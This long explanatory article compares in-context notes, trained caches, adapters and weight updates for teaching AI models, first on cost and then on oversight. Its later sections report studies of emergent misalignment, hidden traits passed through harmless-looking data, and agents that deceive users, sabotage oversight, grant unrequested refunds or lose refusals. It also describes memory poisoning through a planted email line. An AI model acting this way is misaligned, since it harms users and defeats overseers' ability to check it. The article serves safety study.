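The model has to read the manual to compute the cache before it can answer. With standard full attention, ten times as much text takes a hundred times as much computation for attention and ten times as much for the rest of the model.

Developers have several ways to reduce the work. Sliding-window attention lets a token look back only a fixed distance. Sparse attention lets it reach any part of the context but compares it in full with only a selection of earlier tokens. Linear attention, the simplified kind in the regression proof, uses matches without exponentiating them, so the model can regroup the sum:

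Σ *v*ᵢ(*k*ᵢ·*q*) = (Σ *v*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ)*q*

The part in brackets is a fixed-size table that the model updates as each token arrives, instead of keeping the individual keys and values. But a fixed-size table can't preserve every detail of a long manual, and *Cartridges* notes that related designs do worse than full attention on tasks that depend on recall. Some models therefore mix linear and full attention layers. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 have three linear layers for every full one, which cuts the quadratic part of the work to a quarter.

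OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose what their models use, so Epoch AI looked for signs of it in response times. In late 2026 it sent four models prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens, turned reasoning off, and timed the first token of the answer. It then fitted the curve

time = *α* + *βx* + *γx*²

where *x* is the length in millions of tokens and a positive *γ* means the curve bends upward. The first column below comes from these fits. The others give the extra wait for another 10,000 tokens:

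| Model | Wait for first token at 100,000 | Extra wait at 100,000 | Extra wait at 1 million | Extra wait at 10 million (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.3 s | 0.071 s | 0.216 s | 1.66 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.9 s | 0.136 s | 0.324 s | 2.20 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.8 s | 0.129 s | 0.129 s | 0.129 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.8 s | 0.218 s | 0.218 s | 0.218 s |

The last column is far outside the measured range, and no model in the test accepts ten million tokens. Epoch AI calls that column a stress test rather than a forecast.

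The curves for both GPT models clearly bend upward. Sonnet 5's is close to a straight line, which suggests that Anthropic relies much less on full attention. The evidence for Opus 5 is weaker because its response times varied so much that the range of plausible values for *γ* includes both zero and Terra's value.

At the manual's length, the bend hardly matters because it adds less than a tenth of a second to Terra's wait. By these fits, Terra starts its answer sooner than Sonnet 5 up to about 900,000 tokens. The bend would matter for an agent that kept years of work in context. Epoch AI suggests that long histories in context could become economical if costs keep growing linearly, whereas quadratic growth would favour external memory and compaction. OpenAI seems to be reducing the bend, since *γ* was 59% lower for GPT-6.1 Sol than for GPT-6 Sol.

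### The price of each request

These waits apply to text the model hasn't just read. If the provider has kept the manual's cache from an earlier request, the model can skip most of the reading, and the provider charges less. Epoch AI worked out the price of a request to Opus 5 with 100,000 cached tokens, 1,000 new tokens and a 1,000-token answer. A manual that made up the cached tokens would cost 5 cents, the new tokens 0.6 cents and the answer 2.5 cents, for a total of about 8 cents.

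The cache in this example lasts five minutes. At the same prices, putting the manual into the cache costs 62.5 cents. Someone who asks 50 questions in quick succession pays about $3 for the manual. Asking them more than five minutes apart raises that to $31, or somewhat less without caching.

In 2024 Google charged for storage by the hour instead. Willison reported that keeping a cache cost $4.50 per million tokens per hour and halved the input price of $3.50 per million. For this manual, caching cost 45 cents an hour and saved 17.5 cents per request, so it paid off from the third request in an hour.

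Some providers also charge more for long prompts. Input tokens in GPT-5.6 requests, cached or not, cost twice as much once the request exceeds 272,000 tokens. The manual alone is well below that limit, but if the firm added more than 172,000 tokens of work history, it would pay double for the manual too. Anthropic dropped its long-prompt surcharge in March 2026.

### When training pays for itself

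Let *F* be the one-off cost of training the manual in and *s* the saving on each later request. After *N* requests the firm has saved *Ns*, so training pays for itself once

*N* > *F* / *s*

The best source for estimating *F* is *Cartridges*, whose method trains a small KV cache to replace a long text. Training took about 30 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. That is four GPU-hours, which costs $12 at an assumed rent of $3 per GPU-hour.

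To estimate *s*, suppose the firm runs Qwen3-8B on one H100 and an average answer has 500 tokens. For every token it produces, the processor has to read the weights and the whole cache from memory, at about 3.35 terabytes a second. The manual's 14.7 GB adds 4.4 milliseconds per token. *Cartridges* reports an average memory saving of 38.6 times, which would shrink the manual to 0.38 GB and the delay to 0.1 milliseconds. Training then saves about 2.1 seconds per answer, worth $0.0018:

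| Situation | Saving per request | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| One user, cache stays in memory | $0.0018 | 6,700 requests |
| One user, model rereads the manual each time (assumed to take 10 seconds) | $0.010 | 1,200 requests |
| 100 simultaneous users sharing one copy of the cache | $0.000018 | 670,000 requests |

At 50 requests per working day, the first user breaks even after 134 working days, or more than six months. This assumes that the firm has other uses for the processor time it saves. If the processor would otherwise sit idle, faster answers save no money.

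Training the manual into the weights would take about as long to break even with a hundred users as with one, because sharing the manual also reduces the work of keeping it in context. Software can serve many users in one batch, reading the weights only once to produce the next token for each of them. If they all use the same manual, it can also keep a single copy of the cache and read that once. With a hundred users, each request then accounts for a hundredth of the reading, so training saves a hundredth as much per request. A hundred people making 50 requests each per day would break even at 670,000 requests, after 134 days, the same time as for one person. This estimate leaves out the arithmetic of comparing each user's tokens with the manual's keys, which sharing doesn't reduce, so the real break-even would come somewhat sooner.

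Training is more useful when each user has a different manual. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so after loading the weights it has room for only four full caches of 14.7 GB, but about 160 trained caches of 0.38 GB. *Cartridges* reports 26.4 times as many tokens per second in this kind of case, where many users have different texts. A provider would have to train on each manual separately, but could do so overnight on idle processors.

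A customer who pays by the request would spend $250 a day at Opus 5 prices to include the cached manual in 5,000 requests, whether or not the provider shares one copy among them. If the provider offered to train the manual in for $1,000 and then stopped charging for it, the customer would break even in four days. Epoch AI cautions that prices don't necessarily reflect the provider's costs, so the customer could save far more than the provider does.

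Training saves money only if the firm reaches the break-even point before the manual is next revised. One user makes about 250 requests a week, so with weekly revisions and a break-even point of 6,700 requests, the firm would lose money by training on each version. If an engineer also spends a day checking the retrained model, at $500, the break-even point for one user rises to about 284,000 requests, which would take more than twenty years to reach.

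If the manual is in context, the firm can edit a line and the software recomputes the cache from that line onwards. Because each token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it, putting the pages that change most at the end reduces recomputation. The firm could also train the stable parts into the weights and keep recent amendments in context.

Retrieval often takes fewer resources than either option. Five relevant pages come to about 2,000 tokens and take 0.29 GB, less than the trained cache, so training would save hardly any memory. The advantage is smaller at Opus 5 prices, because the retrieved pages change between requests and are billed as new text. They cost 1.25 cents, compared with 5 cents for the whole cached manual. Beyond 8,000 tokens, or about 20 pages, retrieval costs more than carrying the whole manual. Retrieval saves money only if the search finds the right pages,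 which it failed to do with Brandt's special prices.

### Training a small cache offline

The estimate of *F* depends on the training being effective, and simply training on the manual's text isn't enough. In *Cartridges*, a cache trained to predict the text of a financial report could reproduce it almost perfectly with 107 times less memory than the full cache, but it did badly on questions that required more than recitation.

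Context distillation avoids this. One copy of the model, the teacher, answers questions with the manual in context, and training changes a second copy, the student, until its probabilities without the manual match the teacher's. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D* = Σ *p*(*y*) log [*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*)]

where *p*(*y*) is the teacher's probability for each possible next token *y* and *q*(*y*) is the student's. Suppose the question is whether the discount covers freight. With the manual, the teacher gives "no" a probability of 95% and "yes" 5%. Without it, the student gives 40% and 60%, so *D* is 0.70. Once training has raised the student's "no" to 90%, *D* is only 0.02.

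In *Cartridges*, the model generates the questions by reading a passage of 512 to 4,096 tokens and holding a short conversation with itself about it. Five kinds of generic instruction, such as summarising the passage or suggesting a use for it, keep the conversations varied. *Cartridges* trains the small cache on these conversations. Because the model reads one passage at a time, the full text can be longer than its context window.

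On average, the trained caches worked as well as having the text in context. They used from about 10 times less memory on patient records to 100 times less on research papers. The second figure is weaker evidence because, for the papers, the researchers measured how much probability the model gave to reference answers, not whether its own answers were correct. For a firm with a long manual, the test on the 484,000-token Kalamang textbook is more relevant. A Llama model with a 128,000-token window translated about as well with a cache trained on the whole textbook as with a hand-prepared 60,000-token selection in context.

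The researchers also compared the cache with a LoRA adapter of similar size. At about 0.6 GB, the adapter scored 4.5 points lower than the cache on Kalamang. As they made the adapter larger, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 54.7% to 45.3%, but it hardly changed with a trained cache. The adapter may have done more damage because it alters the computation on every token, while a cache adds something for the model to attend to.

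Trained caches can also be combined. The researchers trained one on each of several companies' annual reports, then joined them in pairs without further training. The model answered questions about both companies better with a pair than with a single cache or with as much of the two reports as fitted in its context window. A firm could therefore train a separate cache on each chapter of its manual and retrain only the one whose chapter changed, though joining dozens of caches would be a harder test. The method is less promising for a stream of new facts, since trained caches barely helped with changed Wikipedia facts in the July comparison.

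### Generating an adapter in one pass

Half an hour of training on eight processors is too long when someone wants to ask about a document immediately. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the separate training run for each document with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The hypernetwork takes the frozen model's internal representation of a document and produces a LoRA adapter directly. The researchers trained it with context distillation on about 3.2 million texts, so it learned to generate the sort of adapter that distillation is meant to produce.

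They tested it on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with 100 questions about short passages. Scores are relative to the same model with the passage in context:

| Method | Relative score | Time per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question itself | 98.8% | 8.8 s |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 86.6% | 0.09 s |
| Distillation on 100 generated questions | 65.0% | 631 s |
| Distillation on 20 generated questions | 50.6% | 129 s |

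Distillation on the test question shows what an adapter could hold, but nobody knows the question in advance. Distillation on generated questions was still improving at 100 questions, and the researchers expect that it would outperform Doc-to-LoRA with hundreds or thousands more, using much more compute.

Doc-to-LoRA processes a document in a fraction of a second, so it breaks even almost immediately, and accuracy matters more than compute. On documents of up to 32,000 tokens, it kept about 85% of the in-context score on one test but only 48% and 54% on two others. The comparison also favored Doc-to-LoRA, because Gemma's window holds 8,000 tokens and the in-context model received only part of the longer documents. That model scored between 0.34 and 0.39 out of 1.

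Doc-to-LoRA splits long texts into chunks of 8,000 tokens and joins the resulting adapters, so a 100,000-token manual would need 13 adapters. With the same design, they would take about 0.12 GB on Qwen3-8B, less than a hundredth of the size of the manual's KV cache. But recall may not be reliable at that length. In a test that hid a four-digit number in filler text, accuracy was close to perfect only up to about 40,000 tokens, and a manual contains much more information to recall.

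An adapter made from one text can also worsen answers about others. When Charakorn and colleagues replaced the relevant passage with an unrelated book chapter, the model scored 0.126 with the chapter in an adapter and 0.175 with it in context. Even an adapter made from a single sentence telling the model it was a useful assistant cut the score from 0.201 to 0.096. The researchers suspect that the hypernetwork learned to treat every question as being about the document, because all its training questions were. Adding unrelated questions to the training data might fix this. Without a fix, a firm would have to decide for each request whether to load the manual's adapter, which brings back part of the search problem.

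This approach suits a manual that changes often. *vSFT* (2026) points out that the firm can store and edit the manual as text and generate an adapter only when needed, so a revision requires one more pass instead of a training run. But keeping a separate adapter for every document could become impractical. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that generated adapters combine better when the hypernetwork's intermediate results are merged before it produces the final weights. The merged adapter stays the same size however many documents it covers. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes a newer generator that produces the weights for all layers together, whereas Doc-to-LoRA treats each layer separately.

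### Consolidating text into the weights

The method in *Cortex* again requires a training run for each update, but aims to make a lasting change to the model with little harm to its other abilities. It trains a few new parameters in the feed-forward parts of each layer, which process one token at a time, and leaves attention unchanged. In most of the paper's comparisons, it recovered more of what the text had taught than other methods that did equally little damage to the model.

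The paper measures success by the share of the text's benefit that survives without the text:

consolidation rate = (score after training − score without the text) / (score with the text − score without the text)

If the model gets 40% of invoices right without the manual, 90% with it and 80% after training, the rate is 40/50, or 80%. These are results for a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. The ranges cover the two versions of the method, one that adjusts existing weights and one that adds new units:

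| What the text taught | Length in tokens | Consolidation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 changed facts | 809 | 89–91% |
| How to use 15 new software packages | 5,152 | 66–74% |
| Lessons from earlier attempts at simulated household tasks | Up to about 2,000 | 128–133% |

The software documentation is the closest match to a manual. The model had to write working code from documentation that was no longer in its context, and it kept 98% to 99% of its performance on other tests. On the household tasks, the trained model did better than the original model with the lessons in context. But its training also included successful attempts at such tasks, so the result doesn't show that training on a text works better than keeping the same text in context. The model trained on household tasks also lost about 12% of its performance on other tests.

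After 50 factual updates in a row, the better version correctly answered 95% of direct questions about the new facts, but only 49% of questions that required a further inference. On a customer-service test with another model, one version scored lower than the model did without any text. The text had raised success by only four points, so there was little improvement for training to preserve.

Revising the manual would also take care, because later updates can interfere with what earlier ones taught, even though each update trains only new numbers and freezes the earlier ones. The method counters this by replaying questions about old facts. After 25 further updates, accuracy on early facts stayed above 96% with replay, but without it fell to 40.5% for the version that adds units and 8% for the one that adjusts existing weights. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published in October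 2026, proposes a separate "sleep" phase in which a model integrates new facts, also to limit forgetting.

The longest text in these tests was 5,152 tokens of documentation, about a twentieth of the firm's manual. Length alone didn't predict difficulty, since this documentation was trained in more successfully than 599 tokens of instructions not to discuss certain people, but that remains untested at 100,000 tokens. In the same paper, Doc-to-LoRA scored 95% on single facts but 24% on all 50 at once, so success with small pieces doesn't reliably predict success with a whole manual.

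Once an update is part of the main weights, the manual needs no cache, and the version that adjusts existing weights doesn't enlarge the model. This suits a provider whose customers all use the same manual. A provider with a different manual for each customer would need a separate copy of the weights for each one, unless it keeps the additions separate from the shared model. For a model like Qwen3-8B, each copy takes 16.4 GB, more than the 14.7 GB that the manual takes in context.

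## Readable notes and unreadable weight changes under oversight

A firm that compares only running costs leaves out the work of checking what its model has learned. An accountant might check by reading the assistant's notes, or an outside auditor might check by testing the model. How much either can find out depends on whether the lessons are stored as text or in trained parameters.

### One lesson stored twice

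Suppose the invoicing assistant has to learn to charge freight once per order, even if the goods arrive in several deliveries. The firm adds this rule as a line in the assistant's memory file, alongside other lessons. For a second copy of the assistant, it trains an adapter on a month of corrected invoices, which teach the freight rule along with several others. An overseer can do the following with each:

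| Task | Line in the memory file | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Read the lesson | Open the file | Not possible; test the model and infer what it learned |
| Trace where it came from | Look up who or what wrote the line, if the software logs this | Look up the training invoices, but not which of them caused a given answer |
| Compare two versions | See which words changed | Run both versions on the same invoices |
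| Delete this lesson only | Delete the line and any copies of it | Train again without the relevant invoices |
| Undo everything since last month | Restore last month's file | Load last month's adapter |
| Test the model without its lessons | Remove the file | Remove the adapter |

On the last two tasks the adapter is as good as the file, provided that the firm keeps old versions and doesn't merge the adapter into the main weights. The file is better for reading, tracing and deleting a single lesson. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* similarly argues that once training has spread an experience across the weights, it is hard to tell how far its influence reaches, and the experience is much harder to trace or delete than it would be in an external store.

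Readable notes help most when the lesson is wrong. Suppose every freight correction in the training set involves two invoices to one customer in the same week. The adapter might encode the intended rule, or it might make the model leave freight off any second invoice in a week, even one for a separate order. Both rules fit the training invoices, so the overseer can tell them apart only by thinking to test the model on two separate orders. If the assistant had written the mistaken rule in its notes, the accountant could have spotted it by reading them.

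### Keeping the model that was tested

Developers test a model before release, for example by asking it for dangerous instructions or giving it chances to deceive a user. The results apply to the released model as long as its weights stay fixed. *Learning on the Job* (2026) lists a new round of evaluation and safety checks among the burdens of every weight update. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, argue that for a deployed model this "loss of certification" matters more than the computing time. Benchmark reports, security reviews and outside approvals all refer to one set of weights, and an update produces a different set.

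Chan pointed out in her ICML talk that many techniques for evaluating models, and for aligning them so that they behave as people intend, also assume a single unchanging base model. Amodei said in another interview in February 2026, with the columnist Ross Douthat, that fixed weights make a model's alignment "a constant thing", which has made the problem easier so far. He suggested that one way to keep AI safe might be to do without continual learning, perhaps under an international treaty, though he was sceptical that such treaties would work.

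Even some supporters of weight updates accept this argument. Aubakirova and Bornstein say that separating training from deployment supports safety, auditing and governance. If a model updates continuously, nobody can certify it once and rely on the result.

A note can also have a narrower effect than a weight update. *Membrane* (2026), a paper on memory for safety filters, observes that a new memory affects only the requests that retrieve it, whereas fine-tuning on a small set of attacks can shift the filter's decisions on all requests. This advantage is limited to retrieved notes, because a line in a file that the assistant reads at the start of every session can affect all its work.

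### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known evidence that weight updates can have unexpected effects is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

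Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and also fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They asked each model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and counted answers that showed an intention to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers in any of these fields made the model misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. A model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

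The effect doesn't require examples of bad answers written by someone else. Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. The model received only a score for each of its own answers, yet it too became misaligned in many of the fields.

Later work has found high rates of misaligned answers in models trained to show the effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three such models with 168 questions from outside their training subjects. The rate was 26.8% after medical training, 34.5% after financial training and 27.3% after sports training.

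Records of real work contain mistakes, so a firm could train its assistant on bad advice without intending to. When Wang and colleagues mixed right and wrong answers in training data, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were wrong. An accountant's corrections should contain far fewer errors than either threshold. An agent that trains on its own unchecked work could come closer to those levels. Wang and colleagues also note that much smaller shares of poisoned data changed a model's behaviour in other research.

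Rewards that a model can earn by cheating are a more realistic danger. A model trained in a way that taught it to cheat on real programming problems scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but it deceived users and sabotaged oversight more often than before the training. An overseer who relied on that test would have approved the update.

Even training data with nothing malicious in it may cause some misalignment. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes models trained on odd but harmless preferences. With unusual aesthetic tastes, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned, and with scatological preferences, 47 of 1,039 did (4.5%). Another study found 4.0% after training on bad code. The 2026 paper concludes that harmless changes in training data can cause emergent misalignment. However, the test may count some merely strange answers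 as misaligned.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is more predictable than it first seemed. Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely a model's internal representation of each test question resembled its representation of the training data. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Presenting the same training content as code instead of advice cut misalignment by about half on average.

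This could help an overseer decide which questions to test first after an update. It is less useful for deciding whether to allow the update, because it ranks questions by risk for data already known to be harmful and doesn't show whether a new dataset is harmful.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Reading the training data would be a good safeguard if harmful data always looked harmful. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that it need not. They called their finding subliminal learning, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in this form:

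1. The researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. Software discards every answer that contains anything but numbers and separators.
3. The researchers fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal, although it has trained only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues found this reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but only with some animals in a small open Qwen model.

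Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. It depended on the width of the LoRA adapter, was weak if the adapter was too narrow or too wide, and disappeared when they trained the full weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. In these tests the system prompt told the model that it was Qwen, told it that it was ChatGPT, or was empty. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. These are the percentages for students of a wolf-loving teacher, with an adapter of width 32:

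| System prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| ChatGPT | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |
| None | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |

The trait was strong only when the student had the same named identity in training and in testing. This makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to pass on a trait, but also makes the trait easy to miss. An auditor who tested the student in the middle row under the name Qwen would have found fewer mentions of wolves than in the original model.

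These limits give little reassurance to a firm that updates a deployed assistant. Adapters are among the cheapest ways to do so, and the firm would probably use the same system prompt in training and in use. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the teacher and student also had to share a base model or behave alike. Context distillation meets this condition because the teacher is a copy of the student. The teacher must still have a bad trait to pass on, which it could have acquired from an earlier faulty update.

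A trait can survive many rounds of such training. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 90 examples to prefer owls. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on number lists generated by the fine-tuned model, trained another fresh copy on lists generated by the first copy, and continued for ten rounds. Averaged over three such chains, the models mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers after the first round and 21.1% after the tenth. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. The researchers had picked two of the three starting models because most of their output passed the numbers-only filter, so a typical chain might preserve the trait less well.

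Without the system prompt, the tenth-round models stopped mentioning owls. But a measurement of their internal activity still showed a shift towards the owl-loving models on every question. Behavioural tests alone would have suggested that the trait was gone.

An overseer may also test for the wrong trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that student models sometimes picked up a trait related to the teacher's rather than the same one.

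### What reading the notes can miss

Notes also act through weights that nobody can read, so an overseer can read every line and still fail to foresee their effects. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent with frozen weights fix software bugs and write down strategies from its attempts. After three rounds, they gave it requests for harmful code. The agent's refusal rate was 99.4% without the strategies and 54.4% with them in its context, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

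The weights had not changed, but a firm using such an agent would be running a system that no one had tested. Deleting the strategies would restore the original refusals, but someone would first have to notice the problem, and advice on fixing bugs gives little reason to look for one. The researchers compared the strategies only with an empty memory, so the cause could be their advice or just the presence of extra text.

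Accurate notes can mislead an agent too. Shao and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that starts offering refunds nobody requested because its records show that refunds earn good ratings. Every record is true, so an auditor who checks them one at a time will find no mistake. In 40 hand-written cases of this kind, leading models from 2025 chose the action with the best past ratings, against the interests of the user or the firm, more than 60% of the time.

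The same study found that models became less safe after training on tasks they had generated themselves. One agent that operated a computer stopped avoiding phishing sites. The experiments on notes show that freezing a model's weights is not enough to preserve safe behaviour. They used different models and tests from the experiments on weights, so the results don't show which kind of learning is more dangerous.

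A note can also leave out the reason that matters. An assistant that has learned Harlow never queries small charges might write only that Harlow's invoices need no second check. The accountant would then read a sensible-looking rule without learning that it rests on Harlow's inattention.

The volume of notes is another obstacle to oversight. If a firm runs 50 assistants and each writes ten notes a day, an overseer who spends one minute on each note needs more than eight hours a day to read them all.

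Some notes may come from an attacker. Suppose a customer's email includes the sentence "For your records, our account is exempt from freight", and the assistant saves it as a fact. Ding and colleagues warn that planted text can take effect long after the attacker's session has ended. Filtering the current request doesn't help then, because the false rule is already in the store. A record of where each note came from would let the overseer find the false note. Deleting that note may not be enough, since the same claim can survive in a summary made from it.

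Readable memory therefore supports oversight only if the software around it keeps such records and can undo changes. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that researchers had paid more attention to storing and retrieving information than to governing or removing it. They call rollback the rarest capability. Readability also helps unauthorized readers, as *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, points out. Attackers have extracted private text from agents' memories, but also from trained weights.

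Keeping a lesson outside the main weights doesn't by itself make it readable. Like a memory file, a trained KV cache is a separate file that the firm can store and delete, but it consists of numbers. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* notes that caches in general are hard to inspect or to edit one fact at a time. For an overseer, a trained cache has the same drawbacks as an adapter.

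### Removable updates and better measurements

Supporters of weight updates can reply that engineers can version the updates and remove them. *In-Cell Learning*, by Liu and colleagues, describes a method that makes removal exact. Compressed models often round each weight to one of 16 levels. If two neighbouring levels are 0.10 and 0.20, training can move a weight from 0.10 to 0.13 and rounding will still return it to 0.10. The method keeps every change small enough for rounding to undo and stores the changes in a separate file, so subtracting them restores the released model. Training with this method added 83% to 99% of a set of real facts to released Qwen and Gemma models.

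This keeps the tested model available to return to, but the firm's customers still use the updated one. Liu and colleagues say they don't claim the original test results apply to it. Over one cycle of six tasks, a model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 13.7 points. Exact removal is useful once someone has found a problem, but finding it is harder. Removing a whole update also removes every useful lesson in it and any later lessons that depend on it.

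Better interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could make problems easier to find. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler patterns called features, and found one that was usually active on speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature made GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. The feature became more active even when only 5% of the training data was bad, though behavioural tests still showed no misalignment.

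Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features in normal models made up to 62% of their answers misaligned, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought the rate nearly back to normal. Further training can also repair a model quickly. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated misaligned answers in their insecure-code model by training it on no more than 200 correct examples, though some other bad behaviours did not fully return to their original level.

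These methods work best when researchers already know what they are looking for. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had already identified the misbehaviour and had questions that reliably produced it. Vo and colleagues likewise built their internal measurement from models they had trained to favour owls. A method that detects one failure may also miss another. In one model, Li and colleagues found almost no similarity between the internal direction linked to misalignment from bad medical advice and the one linked to misalignment from insecure code. When they removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice, its misalignment increased.

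*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to find hidden traits without knowing them in advance. If the same teacher produces several datasets, the weight updates from those datasets should differ in what they teach about each task but share the teacher's trait. Averaging the updates cancels much of the task-specific content and makes the trait easier to see. The method assumes that the trait enters every update consistently and isn't needed for the tasks. It also requires more than one update, so a firm with a single adapter couldn't use it.

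Progress in interpretability would also help overseers with notes, because it could show how a model uses what it reads. It would most narrow the gap in readability between notes and weight changes if it let overseers list everything a model had learned from an update, but none of these interpretability methods comes close to that.

### Whether oversight justifies weaker learning

Suppose weight learning became cheap enough for a provider to train each customer's lessons into a separate adapter every week. With 1,000 customers, that would create 52,000 updated models a year. Having a person check each one for half an hour would take 26,000 hours, the work of about 13 full-time employees. Automated tests would reduce this work, but they would find only the problems their designers had anticipated. Customers would also no longer share one tested model, so a safe result for one would be weak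 evidence that the others were safe.

Whether this justifies keeping lessons in text depends on how much learning the firm would give up, which is probably little for rules like the invoicing firm's. In *Learning on the Job*, an agent with frozen weights took notes on simulated banking tasks. When it was told whether it had succeeded, its success rate was 1.6 times that of an agent with only a fixed set of documents. When it also received the correct solution after a failure, its success rate was 2.6 times as high as that agent's. However, it attempted each task four times, so part of the gain may have come from repeating a recorded solution.

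Some skills, perhaps including recognising a tumour's texture, can't be taught through written notes. Refusing the weight update then means doing without the skill. A hospital could accept an unreadable update to a model that only labels scans, because the hospital can measure the error rate on known cases and the model has few other ways to cause harm. An agent that can send email and make payments needs much broader checks, because emergent misalignment can appear in tasks unrelated to the new skill. For such an agent, slower or weaker learning through written notes may well be worth accepting, provided that someone reviews the notes and tests the agent with them.

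*RADE* suggests a compromise. The system keeps new lessons in memory, where people can correct or delete them, and trains only those that have proved stable into the weights. Weight updates would be infrequent, and developers would rerun earlier tests after each one to check that nothing had got worse. This suits a discount rule that has held for a year. It suits open-ended learning less well, because if a skill has to be in the weights before other skills can build on it, each step has to wait for the next round of training and tests.
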